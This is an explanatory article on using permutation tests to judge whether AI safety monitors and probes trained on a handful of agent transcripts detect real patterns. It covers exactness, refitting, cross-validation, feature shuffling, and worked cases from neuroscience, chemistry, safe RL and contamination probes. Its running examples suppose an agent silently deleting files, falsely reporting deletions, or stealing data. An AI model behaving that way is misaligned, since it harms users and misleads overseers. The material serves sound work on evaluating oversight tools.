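# Permutation tests for safety monitors and formulas learned from few examples

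## What a permutation test assumes and what it can show with few examples

A permutation test checks whether a set of measurements is related to a set of labels. A researcher computes a score for the real pairing, then shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the score after each shuffle, and counts how often a shuffle scores at least as well as the real pairing. If shuffles rarely do, chance is a poor explanation of the real score. Ronald Fisher described the idea in 1935. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, list permutation tests among the most commonly used statistical tools in genomics, where a laboratory may measure thousands of genes in a handful of tissue samples.

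AI safety has a similar shortage of samples. A safety monitor is a model or rule that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity for harmful behaviour, so that a person or another program can step in when the score is high. To learn a monitor from data, developers need examples of both harmful and harmless behaviour, and harmful examples are scarce. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) does ordinary work most of the time, so a week of logs can hold thousands of harmless transcripts and none that show the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Developers can stage harmful episodes, but somebody has to write each scenario and read each result, and staged episodes tend to resemble one another. For the worst behaviours, nobody wants to wait for a large sample to build up.

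With few examples, a flexible learning procedure will nearly always find some difference between the harmful transcripts and the harmless ones. The harmful transcripts might happen to be longer, or to mention a spreadsheet. Overfitting means fitting accidental differences like these, which are present in the training examples but do not recur in new ones. A formula that a computer search finds from a dozen measurements may be overfitted in the same way.

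A team might learn a monitor from twelve transcripts of an AI agent, six harmful and six harmless. The monitor scores each transcript, and higher scores should mean more harm. The usual measure of how well the scores separate harmful from harmless transcripts is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Pairing each harmful transcript with each harmless one makes 36 pairs. If the harmful transcript scores higher in 29 of them, the AUROC is 29/36, or about 0.81. Chance gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

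In the simpler case, the team fixed its monitor beforehand using other material and none of the twelve transcripts. If the team used these labels to build the monitor, the test requires refitting, which means repeating the whole learning procedure on every shuffle. The next section covers refitting.

### Why the rank of the real labels gives an exact test

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, which here is that the labels are unrelated to the inputs. If it is true, a transcript's score carries no information about whether the transcript is harmful. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the real one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis, and many fields use 0.05 as the threshold. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

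A permutation test needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. For the twelve transcripts, this means that if harm has nothing to do with the scores, every ordering of the labels is equally probable. In a drug trial, the experimenter can guarantee something like this by assigning treatments at random. Harm is not randomly assigned to transcripts, so here exchangeability is an assumption about how the team obtained them. It can fail, for instance, when several transcripts come from one scenario and so tend to share both a label and a score.

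Given exchangeability, the argument for the test is short.

1. Hold the twelve scores fixed. There are 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 ways to choose which six of them carry the label "harmful", and the real labels are one of the 924.
2. Compute the AUROC under every one of these labelings. The resulting list of 924 values is the same whichever labeling happens to be the real one.
3. If the null hypothesis is true, exchangeability makes each of the 924 labelings equally likely to be the real one.
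4. Let p be the share of labelings, the real one included, that score at least as well as the real one. The real labeling is then no likelier than any other to sit near the top of the list, so p comes out at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and the same holds for any other threshold.

This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or a large sample. The guarantee is as good for twelve transcripts as for twelve thousand, which is what people usually mean when they call the test exact. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove the general version in a few lines. Their proof replaces the real data with a random rearrangement. Under the null hypothesis, this changes no probabilities, and the cut-off score stays the same because the list of scores does. The chance of a false alarm is therefore the average share of rearrangements that score above the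 cut-off, which cannot exceed the threshold.

The list stays the same only if the set of permitted relabelings is closed. The set must include leaving the labels alone and the reverse of every shuffle in it, and doing any two of its shuffles in succession must give a shuffle that is also in the set. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) also treats this structure as the key to the argument. The set of all relabelings meets these conditions, but the set of balanced shuffles, in which each new class takes exactly three transcripts from each old one, does not. The 400 balanced shuffles of the twelve transcripts leave out the real labels, and each one cancels any accidental difference between the real classes. The shuffled scores therefore fall too close to chance, and the real score stands out when it should not. Balanced shuffles look like the fairest possible mixtures, and Hemerik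 and Goeman point out that several published studies have used them.

Suppose a fixed monitor scores the twelve transcripts. If all six harmful transcripts score above all six harmless ones, only the real labeling reaches an AUROC of 1, so p = 1/924, or about 0.001. If one of the 36 harmful-harmless pairs is in the wrong order, two labelings, including the real one, do at least as well, so p = 2/924.

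Further down the list, many labelings share the same AUROC. Forty-three labelings put at least 29 pairs in the right order, and 61 put at least 28. The p-value therefore jumps from 0.047 to 0.066, so a team that uses a threshold of 0.05 will raise a false alarm only 4.7% of the time. Hemerik and Goeman call a test "exact" if its false-alarm rate equals the threshold and conservative if the rate is lower. Ties among the monitor's scores, which are common when it can only answer yes or no, often make the test even more conservative.

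### Random shuffles and the added ones

A laptop gets through 924 labelings at once. With twenty harmful and twenty harmless transcripts there are about 138 billion, and nobody enumerates those, least of all if each one requires a new round of learning. The usual practice is to draw B random shuffles, count the number b that score at least as well as the real labels, and compute

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

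The formula adds one to b and to B because the real labeling is one of the possible labelings. With B shuffles there are B + 1 labelings in total, and under the null hypothesis the real one is equally likely to take any rank among them. The chance that no shuffle matches or beats it is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives when b = 0.

Many people leave the ones out of (b + 1)/(B + 1) and report b/B, as an estimate of how often a shuffle would do as well. Phipson and Smyth acknowledge that this estimate is unbiased but show that using it as a p-value makes the test invalid. With 20 shuffles, b/B is at or below 0.05 whenever b is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis that happens with probability 2/21, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real one of 9.5%. The discrepancy shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, but b/B can still equal zero. Phipson and Smyth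 give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can change a zero. Someone who screens thousands of candidate features for a monitor has the same problem.

Hemerik and Goeman accept the formula but find its original justification incomplete. The shuffled datasets are all rearrangements of the same twelve scores, but Phipson and Smyth reason as if the datasets were independent draws under the null hypothesis. The formula still holds because the set of relabelings is closed, which makes the real labels, given the scores, behave like one more random draw from that set.

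When the random shuffles can repeat, the formula slightly overstates the p-value. For five examples against five, with 100 shuffles and no match, Phipson and Smyth give the exact value as 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. This error is conservative, and sampling is unnecessary when there are few enough possible shuffles to list them all.

The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can get. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models' test results, gives the resolution of a sampled p-value as 1/(N + 1) for N shuffles, so 99 shuffles can never return a p-value below 0.01. More computing time allows more shuffles, which lowers this limit but not the one set by the number of examples.

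### The score a monitor needs at each sample size

If only one relabeling gives the best score, the smallest attainable p-value is one divided by the number of distinct permitted relabelings. Three harmful and three harmless transcripts allow 20 relabelings. A monitor that separates them perfectly gets p = 1/20 = 0.05, exactly the conventional threshold, and one that misranks one of the nine harmful-harmless pairs gets 0.10. A two-sided test also counts scores as far below chance as the real score is above it. Phipson and Smyth note that when the classes are the same size, swapping the two labels leaves the two-sided statistic unchanged. The 20 relabelings therefore form ten pairs with equal values, and p cannot go below 0.10.

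The AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so the standard tables for U give the score a monitor must reach. The values below are for a one-sided test at 0.05 and assume that the monitor was fixed in advance and scored on fresh examples, with no tied scores.

| Harmful | Harmless | Distinct relabelings | Smallest attainable p-value | Pairs in the right order | AUROC needed |
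|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 9 of 9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 29 of 36 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 73 of 100 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 20 | about 138 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 262 of 400 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,771 | 0.0006 | 49 of 60 | 0.82 |

As the last row shows, a team with only three harmful transcripts can still benefit from adding harmless ones, which are easy to get. With twenty harmless transcripts, the monitor no longer has to be perfect and needs about the same AUROC as with six of each kind. But the extra transcripts have to come from the same sort of task as the harmful ones. If the three harmful transcripts are all about file deletion and the twenty harmless ones are about travel bookings, a monitor can separate them by topic and get a small p-value without having learned anything about harm.

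The 20-against-20 row also shows that a small p-value doesn't establish that a monitor is useful. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.66 puts about a third of all pairs in the wrong order, yet forty transcripts are enough to show that it does better than chance.

A good monitor can also easily fail the test. If a harmful transcript's score is distributed like the highest of three independent draws from the harmless scores, the monitor ranks a harmful transcript above a harmless one three times in four, so its true AUROC is 0.75. The probability of each possible ordering can then be calculated exactly. This monitor reaches p ≤ 0.05 in about 43% of samples with six harmful and six harmless transcripts, and in 25% of samples with three of each.

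For this reason a high p-value does not prove overfitting. It means that shuffled labels often do as well as the real ones, which can happen with six examples of each kind even if the pattern would hold up on a thousand new transcripts. Overfitting concerns how much worse a monitor performs on new examples than on its training examples, so a monitor can overfit and still find a real pattern. One that scores 1.0 on the transcripts it learned from and 0.8 on new ones has done both. A low p-value would correctly reflect the real pattern behind the 0.8, but it would not measure the drop from 1.0, and the team needs new transcripts to measure that.

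### Five training runs against three

The smallest attainable p-value matters just as much when the scarce examples are whole training runs, as in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error under a limit on how much damage it may do. The outcome depends on the random seed that starts the run, so each run naturally counts as one example, and runs are expensive.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained a simulated race car in runs of roughly twenty hours each. Their method uses CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, such as a description of an imminent crash. They compared methods with exact one-sided permutation tests, most using five runs of one method and three of another. Eight runs can be divided into groups of five and three in 56 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, about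 0.018. With three runs of each method, it is 1/20.

Six of the paper's eight comparisons reached the smallest p-value the permutation test could give. The full method had a mean cost of 22.5 over the last ten epochs (an epoch is one round of training), against 43.7 for a version that doesn't weight CLIP's scores by confidence. Yet the paper states that the cost comparisons "do not establish safety differences". In 1,000 evaluation episodes, no car completed any of the route's seven stages, and a car that barely moves has little chance of hitting anything. Across the averages of six methods, cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98. Two methods that drove much further than the rest account for most of that correlation. The other four drove similar distances, but their costs varied by a factor of 2.5. Movement therefore doesn't explain all the differences in cost, but it explains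 enough that low cost can't be taken as evidence of safe driving. The two methods with costs of 22.5 and 43.7 also differed in how often they queried CLIP, which further weakens that comparison.

That paper dates from September 2026. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), came out in June with the same method, training seeds and eight pairs of methods, and many of the same table entries. The two papers are successive accounts of one study and should not count as two pieces of evidence. The changes are mostly in interpretation. In June, Tetteh and Fleming took the p-values of 0.018 to strengthen their safety claims considerably, and argued that CLIP's scores gave advance warning of collisions. By September they had tested for such warning and found none. The main result from a second driving simulator also changed. In June, the rate of very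 costly episodes in medium traffic fell from 41% to 26%, but in September, under a revised evaluation procedure, it rose from 26% to 28%.

The test results also changed slightly between versions. The June text reports six comparisons at their minimum p-value, but its table shows seven. By September there were six, because p for the reward the programs collected had risen from 1/56 to 7/56. That count depends on averaging each run over its last ten epochs, and it falls to three if only the final epoch is used. With so few runs, a single result can move a comparison off its minimum. In Tetteh and Fleming's seed-by-seed figures for the final epoch, one of the five runs of the full method had a cost of 36.4, and one of the three runs without the confidence weighting had a cost of 23.4. The two sets of runs therefore overlap, a second relabeling gives a more extreme result than the real one, and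 p doubles to 2/56.

The choice of baseline mattered more than any of this. The full method's five runs had lower evaluation cost than three runs of a standard algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, with different training settings (p = 1/56). Against two PPO-Lagrangian runs with matched settings, the full method's evaluation cost was higher, and p was 19/21.

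## Shuffling the labels and refitting the whole model

Few teams can fix a monitor beforehand and keep all twelve transcripts for testing it. Teams usually learn the monitor from the same transcripts, which makes the simple test invalid. Suppose the monitor is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, and each transcript supplies 2,048 activation values. A linear classifier with that many inputs can separate twelve transcripts perfectly under any labeling, barring exact coincidences in the numbers. If the team trains the probe on the real labels, holds it fixed and then shuffles the labels, only the real labeling gets an AUROC of 1. The p-value is then 1/924 even when the activations are pure noise.

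Refitting the probe to each shuffled labeling removes the error. The probe still scores 1 every time, so p = 1, and the team's perfect score is no evidence of a real link between the probe's inputs and the labels.

### Repeating every choice that used the labels

1. Run the whole learning procedure on the real labels and record its score, T.
2. Shuffle the labels among the transcripts and leave the inputs as they are.
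3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels and record the new score.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number b of shuffles that score at least T.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The argument for exactness carries over from the fixed monitor. However elaborate the procedure is, it takes in a labeling and returns one number, so the 924 labelings still give a single list of scores. This works only if the team treats the real labels exactly as it treats the shuffled ones. Every choice that depended on the labels the first time has to happen again in step 3:

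- Feature selection. A team that kept the 50 activations that differed most between harmful and harmless transcripts must pick 50 again, using the shuffled classes.
- The layer of the language model from which the probe reads.
- The strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.
- The prompt, if the monitor is itself a language model that reads transcripts. With a fixed list of candidate prompts this is cheap, because the model scores each transcript once per prompt and each shuffle only needs a new winner.
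- The threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, if the score depends on it.
- The random seed, if the team tried several and kept the best.

Steps that never use the labels, such as rescaling each activation to a common range, give the same result on every shuffle, so they only need to be run once. But somebody might have read the labeled transcripts, noticed that the harmful ones involved deleted files, and written a prompt about deletion. No program can repeat that judgment on shuffled labels, so the prompt can only be tested fairly on new transcripts.

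### Choosing the best of 24 layers

Suppose the team has 24 ready-made probes, one for each layer of a language model, all trained on other material. It uses the twelve transcripts only to choose among them, and the best probe has an AUROC of 29/36. Shuffling the labels for that one probe gives p = 43/924, or 0.047, just as for a monitor fixed in advance. But the team looked at 24 probes. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, and the layers behave independently, the chance that at least one probe reaches 29/36 is

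1 − (1 − 43/924)²⁴ ≈ 0.68.

If the layers were independent, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would therefore have a real rate of about 68%. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so the rate for an actual model would be lower, but the team can't easily say by how much.

It doesn't have to. It can use the maximum over layers as its score,

T = max over ℓ of AUROC(ℓ),

where ℓ is the layer. On each shuffle the team computes the AUROC of all 24 probes under the same shuffled labels and keeps the highest, whichever layer it comes from. Since all 24 scores share one shuffle, any correlation between layers carries over into the null distribution (the scores obtained on the shuffled datasets).

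Searching for the best layer can raise the p-value. For any single probe without tied scores, exactly one of the 924 labelings gives an AUROC of 1. With 24 probes, up to 24 labelings do, so p for a perfect best layer can be as high as 24/924, or 0.026. If the best probe puts one pair in the wrong order, up to 48 labelings match or beat it, and p can reach 0.052. So when the layers differ enough, twelve transcripts can give a significant result at the 0.05 level only if some layer separates them perfectly.

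### Training scores, cross-validated scores and fresh data

The algorithm works with any score, but the choice of score decides what the test is about.

When the test uses the training score, p is small only if the procedure fits the real labels better than it fits shuffled ones. This is a fair test for an inflexible procedure, such as an equation with two coefficients, but it is useless for the 2,048-input probe, which can fit any labels. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003) point out in *Permutation Tests for Classification* that the training error is always zero with very high-dimensional data.

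Cross-validation gives a more useful score. The team divides the transcripts into parts called folds, trains on all but one fold, scores the transcripts in that fold, and repeats until every transcript has been scored. Twelve transcripts might make six folds, each with one harmful and one harmless transcript. With refitting, the test then shows whether the procedure can learn something from ten transcripts that carries over to the other two. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes its label test as assessing whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. Computational biologists had already used this test extensively. The paper evaluates it on real and synthetic datasets alongside a second test, which shuffles features within each class.

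Refitting keeps the p-value valid even with a common mistake in cross-validation. If the team selects features using all twelve transcripts before making the folds, the held-out transcripts influence the probe and inflate its AUROC. As long as every shuffle repeats the mistake, the shuffled AUROCs are inflated too, so the p-value is still valid, although the AUROC the team reports can be badly inflated.

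A cross-validated test also evaluates the training procedure more than any particular monitor. Each of the six probes learned from ten transcripts, and the team will probably deploy a seventh, trained on all twelve, that nobody has tested. To test that monitor, the team needs to fix the model and score it on fresh data without refitting it. Holding back three harmful and three harmless transcripts for this would halve the training data, and p still could not go below 0.05.

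### Shuffling before the split

Cross-validation raises the question of when to shuffle the labels, which neuroscientists have studied more than anyone else. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, often with very few examples, a method called multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA). In *MVPA Permutation Schemes*, Etzel (2013) works through one person's data from three scanning runs. In each run, the person did two tasks, with three blocks of each. The classifier learns from two runs and predicts the tasks in the third, and this is repeated so that each run is predicted once.

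Dataset-wise shuffling assigns new labels once, before the split, and keeps them through all three rounds. Fold-wise shuffling draws new labels within each round, so run 1 can have one set of labels when the classifier is trained to predict run 2 and another when it is trained to predict run 3. In either scheme, researchers can shuffle all the labels or only the training labels, which makes four versions.

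Etzel applied all four versions to simulated data. In one simulated dataset the real accuracy was 0.64, and shuffling all the labels gave a p of 0.013 dataset-wise but 0.001 fold-wise. In another, dataset-wise shuffling of all the labels gave 0.061, which is not significant at a threshold of 0.05, while the other three versions gave significant values between 0.028 and 0.036.

Dataset-wise shuffling gives a wider null distribution than fold-wise shuffling. In the real analysis, run 1 keeps the same labels throughout, so an accidental pattern in it can raise or lower the score in more than one round. Dataset-wise shuffling preserves this dependence between rounds. Under fold-wise shuffling the accidents average out, which pulls the shuffled scores towards chance and makes the real score look more unusual. Etzel preferred to shuffle the whole dataset first for designs like this one, but did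 not claim this was always best and warned that the simulations might not resemble real scans.

*Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) found in later simulations that the only valid strategy was to rerun the entire cross-validation on each shuffled dataset. It also found that repeated split-half cross-validation, which trains on half the data and tests on the other half, detected real effects most often, even though its accuracy was slightly lower. For the twelve transcripts, the team should shuffle the labels first and then split. If it wants one harmful and one harmless transcript in every fold, it should remake the folds from the shuffled labels.

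### Brain scans from 100 people, and from one

Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, used label shuffling because brain scans give many measurements of few people, which makes the usual mathematical bounds on a classifier's error too loose to be useful. They compared cortical thickness in 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people of similar age. They averaged each score over 1,000 random splits of the scans into training and test sets, and repeated the whole cross-validation on 10,000 relabeled datasets.

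Accuracy levelled off at about 71% once the classifier had some 40 scans to learn from. With test sets of 10, 20 and 40 scans the accuracy hardly moved, but p fell from 0.17 to 0.05 to 0.007. Golland and Fischl explain that a classifier trained on random labels is less likely to keep up a good score over a larger test set. (They left out the added ones, which with 10,000 shuffles changes p by less than 0.0001.)

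Their design probably also contributed to the fall. The real score averaged over draws from all 100 scans, whereas each shuffled score came from a single draw, of 50 scans for the smallest test set and 80 for the largest. Scores from fewer scans vary more around chance. The shuffled analyses therefore did not quite repeat the real one, and the mismatch was worst where p was highest. It most likely made the test too cautious, which is the safer error.

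A second experiment shows that far fewer examples can be enough when the difference is large. One person looked at faces and houses, with 15 recordings of each. Trained on 20 recordings and tested on six, the classifier reached 93% using the whole cortex (p < 0.05) and 100% using only visually active areas (p < 0.02). Golland and Fischl had located those areas with a separate visual task, so they didn't have to repeat the selection for each shuffle. They would have had to if they had picked the areas that best separated faces from houses. However, they chose the test size partly by its result, since six was the smallest size at which they could show significance.

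Mukherjee and colleagues returned to the dementia scans and tested the classifier on every scan left over from training. As the training set grew, the p-value fell because accuracy improved, then rose because fewer scans remained for the test. The lowest p-value, 0.02, came from a split of 50 and 50.

### Random descriptors in chemistry

Chemists call label shuffling y-randomization, where y is the property they want to predict. They describe each compound by numbers derived from its structure, called descriptors, and often choose a handful from a large pool to build a linear equation. Their usual score is r², the share of the variation in y that the equation accounts for. This is a training score, measured on the compounds used to build the equation, so the test is valid only if they repeat the search through the pool on each shuffle.

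*y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) compared this procedure with variants that replace the property, the descriptors or both with random numbers. Variants that kept the real descriptors gave a lower chance level of r² than those that used random descriptors, because real descriptors are correlated with one another and so offer fewer distinct opportunities for a lucky fit.

Suppose a chemist has twelve compounds and normally distributed values, and keeps only the best of 100 descriptors, all unrelated to y. If the descriptors are also unrelated to each other, the best r² has a median of about 0.53. If they form ten families of near-copies, the chemist is in effect searching ten descriptors, and the median drops to about 0.30.

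*y-Randomization and its variants* recommends comparing an equation with both levels where possible. For a p-value, the shuffles with real descriptors are the right comparison, because they keep the correlations between descriptors that were present in the original search. Random descriptors set a stricter standard but lack the guarantee of a permutation test. Journals often print an equation without the pool its descriptors were chosen from, and a reader can still run the random-descriptor comparison by generating a random pool of the same size. The paper tested several recently published equations, and some failed.

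### Probes for benchmark contamination

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used label shuffling with probes on language models. The aim was to detect contamination, which means that a benchmark's test questions were in a model's training data. A probe learns to tell suspect questions from reference questions that the model has presumably never seen. If it succeeds, the model may have memorised the suspect ones. But the two sets may also differ in wording or length, so Braun trained a second classifier on features that should carry no trace of memorisation, such as character sequences, word counts and another model's predictions. The natural statistic is then

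T = max over ℓ of [BA(ℓ) − BA(nuisance)],

where BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. BA(ℓ) belongs to the probe at layer ℓ and BA(nuisance) to the second classifier. Each shuffle repeats both and takes a new maximum.

Braun defined this statistic, tested it and rejected it. In simulations without any memorisation, the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% level was 3% when the nuisance classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. As features were added and the number of questions stayed the same, the nuisance classifier's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which widened the gap in the probe's favour.

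The test failed because the shuffles did not match the null hypothesis. The simulated sets differed on the surface, so labels and inputs were related even without memorisation, and shuffling destroys that relation too. On shuffled labels both classifiers score around 0.5 and the difference between their scores is near zero, but on the real labels both detect the surface difference, and the one with fewer features detects it better. The search over layers did not cause the failure, since averaging over layers failed almost as badly.

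Braun's replacement is a weighted sum over layers with weights w(ℓ) that add up to zero, so that any constant subtracted from every layer cancels:

T = Σ w(ℓ) × [BA(ℓ) − BA(placebo, ℓ)].

The placebo term is the accuracy of a probe that separates two halves of the reference set. Neither half contains memorised questions, so this accuracy estimates how visible surface differences are at each layer. Braun fixed the weights in advance, so there is no best layer to choose. In one set of simulations without memorisation, where surface differences became easier to detect in later layers, the placebo term reduced false alarms from 72% to 5%.

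Refitting thousands of probes sounds expensive, but ridge regression allows a shortcut. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. If X holds the training activations and y the labels, coded as +1 and −1, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The score of a held-out question is its activations multiplied by w, which is a weighted sum of the training labels, and those weights depend only on the activations and λ. Braun collects them in a matrix Π, with zeros wherever two questions share a fold, so that all the cross-validated scores are Πy. For shuffled labels y*, the product Πy* gives exactly the scores that retraining would give. It also follows the dataset-wise scheme, since one shuffle serves all the folds.

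With 1,000 questions in each set and 2,048 activation values per question, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Braun estimates that refitting the model for every shuffle would take 1.9 hours. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, the more common choice for probes, because its predictions are not linear in the labels. Braun chose λ on an inner split of the training data. If that choice used the labels, it should be repeated for each shuffle, and building the matrix only once skips that step.

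The bootstrap, an alternative to shuffling, draws questions at random with replacement and measures how much the score varies. Braun's version kept the fitted probe fixed, so it missed the variation from training on a different sample. In simulated datasets without memorisation, it raised false alarms 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 2% to 2.5% for shuffling with refitting. Braun generally ran only 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting, so the gap amounts to a few false alarms, but theory predicts a gap in this direction.

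The method's one apparent success on real models came from a step that the shuffles had not repeated. Other researchers had deliberately put the same test questions into the training data of two versions of a model, 7 times for one and 50 times for the other. One of Braun's four tests on these versions gave p = 0.0075, oddly for the version trained on only 7 copies. However, the shuffles had held the placebo term fixed, although it was estimated from a random split of the reference set. Re-estimating it on eight splits showed that it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled scores. Adding that variation to the null distribution raised p to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the finding. The new figure is approximate because it assumes that the placebo's errors are normal and independent of the shuffled scores.

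### What a low p-value supports

If a team repeats every modeling choice for each shuffle and exchangeability holds, a low p-value is evidence that the inputs and labels are related in some way this procedure can detect. A high p-value doesn't rule out relationships the procedure can't detect. For example, if transcripts are harmful when exactly one of two signals is present, a linear probe on those two signals may do no better than chance, however many examples it has.

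The dependence between the data and the labels may still be weak when p is small. Golland and Fischl's dementia classifier got 29% of its test scans wrong, even with p = 0.007.

The test also does not identify why the labels depend on the text. WikiMIA is a collection of Wikipedia texts for testing whether a model has memorised its training data. The texts labelled as seen are older than those labelled as unseen, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun found that a classifier with no access to the model under test could tell them apart with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. A probe on the model's activations would very likely get a low p-value on this dataset. That result would be correct, because the labels do depend on the text, but it would not be evidence that the model had memorised anything.

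Shuffling also can't show how well the monitor would do on other kinds of transcripts, because every shuffled dataset contains the same twelve transcripts. Mukherjee and colleagues make the general point that the test is valid only to the extent that the data represent the population of interest. For example, a monitor that learned from file deletions could pass with p = 1/924 and still miss every case of data theft.

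## Shuffling columns

Researchers shuffle a monitor's inputs to find out which ones carry the pattern, because a low p-value from shuffled labels does not identify them. They keep the labels in place and put the data in a table with one row per transcript and one column per feature, then reorder the values within one or more columns. At least four procedures are called feature permutation, and they don't all test the same null hypothesis.

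Suppose the team records, for each of its twelve transcripts, whether the agent deleted files and whether it told the user that it had. Deleting files silently is harmful, and so is claiming a deletion that never happened, so a transcript is harmful when exactly one answer is yes, a pattern called exclusive or. Each combination of answers appears in three transcripts. Half of the harmful transcripts and half of the harmless ones involve a deletion, so the deletion column alone has an AUROC of 0.5. The reporting column alone also has an AUROC of 0.5, even though the two columns together determine the label.

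For comparison, a second set of twelve transcripts has three for each of the same four combinations, but every deletion is harmful and reporting makes no difference. In both sets, the team learns a lookup table that gives each combination the more common label among its transcripts, then measures the table's accuracy on those same transcripts. The exact p-values below come from counting every possible arrangement. Procedures that shuffle only one column shuffle the deletion column. The first row assumes that the team chose the correct rule in advance.

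| Procedure | Null hypothesis | p if a mismatch is harmful | p if deletion is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column, keep the monitor fixed | The column is unrelated to the labels and other columns jointly | 1/924 | 1/924 |
| Shuffle one column and refit | The same | 4/924 | 4/924 |
| Shuffle each column within each class and refit | Within each class, the columns are unrelated to one another | 2/400 | 1 |
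| Shuffle every column across all transcripts and refit | The columns and the labels are all unrelated to one another | 0.005 | 0.005 |

### How much a fixed monitor relies on a column

Leo Breiman introduced the first procedure in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. If L is the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) and f is the trained model, the importance of column j is

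importance(j) = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where the sum runs over the examples. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead, which they call model reliance: the expected loss with the column scrambled, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and 1 means that it makes no difference. Breiman used a single random shuffle. Fisher and colleagues average over every way of giving one example another example's value, so the estimate doesn't depend on the luck of one shuffle.

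The correct rule for the mismatch transcripts makes no errors, so the ratio is undefined, but the difference can still be computed. If a transcript takes its deletion entry from one of the other eleven, six of those eleven have the opposite entry. The average error therefore rises from 0 to 6/11, or about 0.55. The reporting column has the same importance, so the rule relies heavily on both columns even though each is useless alone.

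But high importance is not evidence of a real pattern. A monitor that had memorised the transcripts' serial numbers would also do much worse once someone shuffled those numbers. A team whose monitor was fixed in advance can test for significance by counting how many shuffles give a loss no higher than the loss on the unshuffled data, then applying the usual formula. This p-value is invalid if the monitor learned from the same transcripts, for the same reason as when a team shuffles labels without refitting.

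A column's importance is also specific to one model, and with few examples many models fit about equally well. One good monitor may rely on transcript length while another doesn't. Fisher and colleagues consider all the models in a chosen class that predict nearly as well as a reference model, and find the lowest and highest reliance on a column among them. If the highest is low, the team can drop the column with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not its dominant factors.

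Their guarantee for this range is of little use with twelve examples. To be 95% sure of an upper or lower limit, it widens the permitted gap in loss between a good model and the reference by

2B√(log(60)/(2n)),

where B is the most by which two models' losses on one example can differ. With n = 12 and a loss of 0 or 1, the extra allowance is 0.83, so even a model that guesses at random counts as a good one. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that intervals from their bounds are impractically wide, and in their applications they use a bootstrap instead.

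Refitting after shuffling a column lets the new model make up for the lost column with the others, so the drop in score measures how much the training procedure depends on that column, regardless of how the original monitor used it. The team should keep the monitor fixed to find out whether it reacts to transcript length, and refit to find out whether they could stop recording length.

Even with refitting, the null hypothesis is that the shuffled column is independent of the other columns as well as the labels. Suppose two columns count tool calls in almost the same way, so that the second adds nothing. Shuffling the second replaces a near-copy with noise, which can mislead a learner that has only twelve transcripts. The cross-validated score may then drop on most shuffles, and the redundant column may get a low p-value even though the team could delete it without hurting performance.

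### Two columns that matter only together

Label shuffling gives both sets of transcripts a p-value of 6/924, because in each set the lookup table can perfectly fit 6 of the 924 labelings. Of the procedures in the table, only the third, Ojala and Garriga's second test, gives the two sets different p-values.

This test shuffles each column separately within the harmful transcripts and within the harmless ones. Each class keeps the same number of deletions and reports, but the shuffling breaks any link between the two within a class. In the mismatch set, three of the six harmful transcripts have a deletion and the other three have a report. There are 20 ways to place the three deletions against the three reports, and another 20 in the harmless class, which makes 400 arrangements. The lookup table is perfect only for the real arrangement and its mirror image, in which deletions and reports always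 occur together in the harmful class and never in the harmless one. Its average accuracy over all 400 is about 0.62. The p-value is therefore 2/400, which is good evidence that the monitor uses the combination.

When every deletion is harmful, the deletion column is all yes in one class and all no in the other. Shuffling within classes can't change that column, so the lookup table is always perfect and p = 1. This p-value is correct because combining the columns doesn't improve the monitor.

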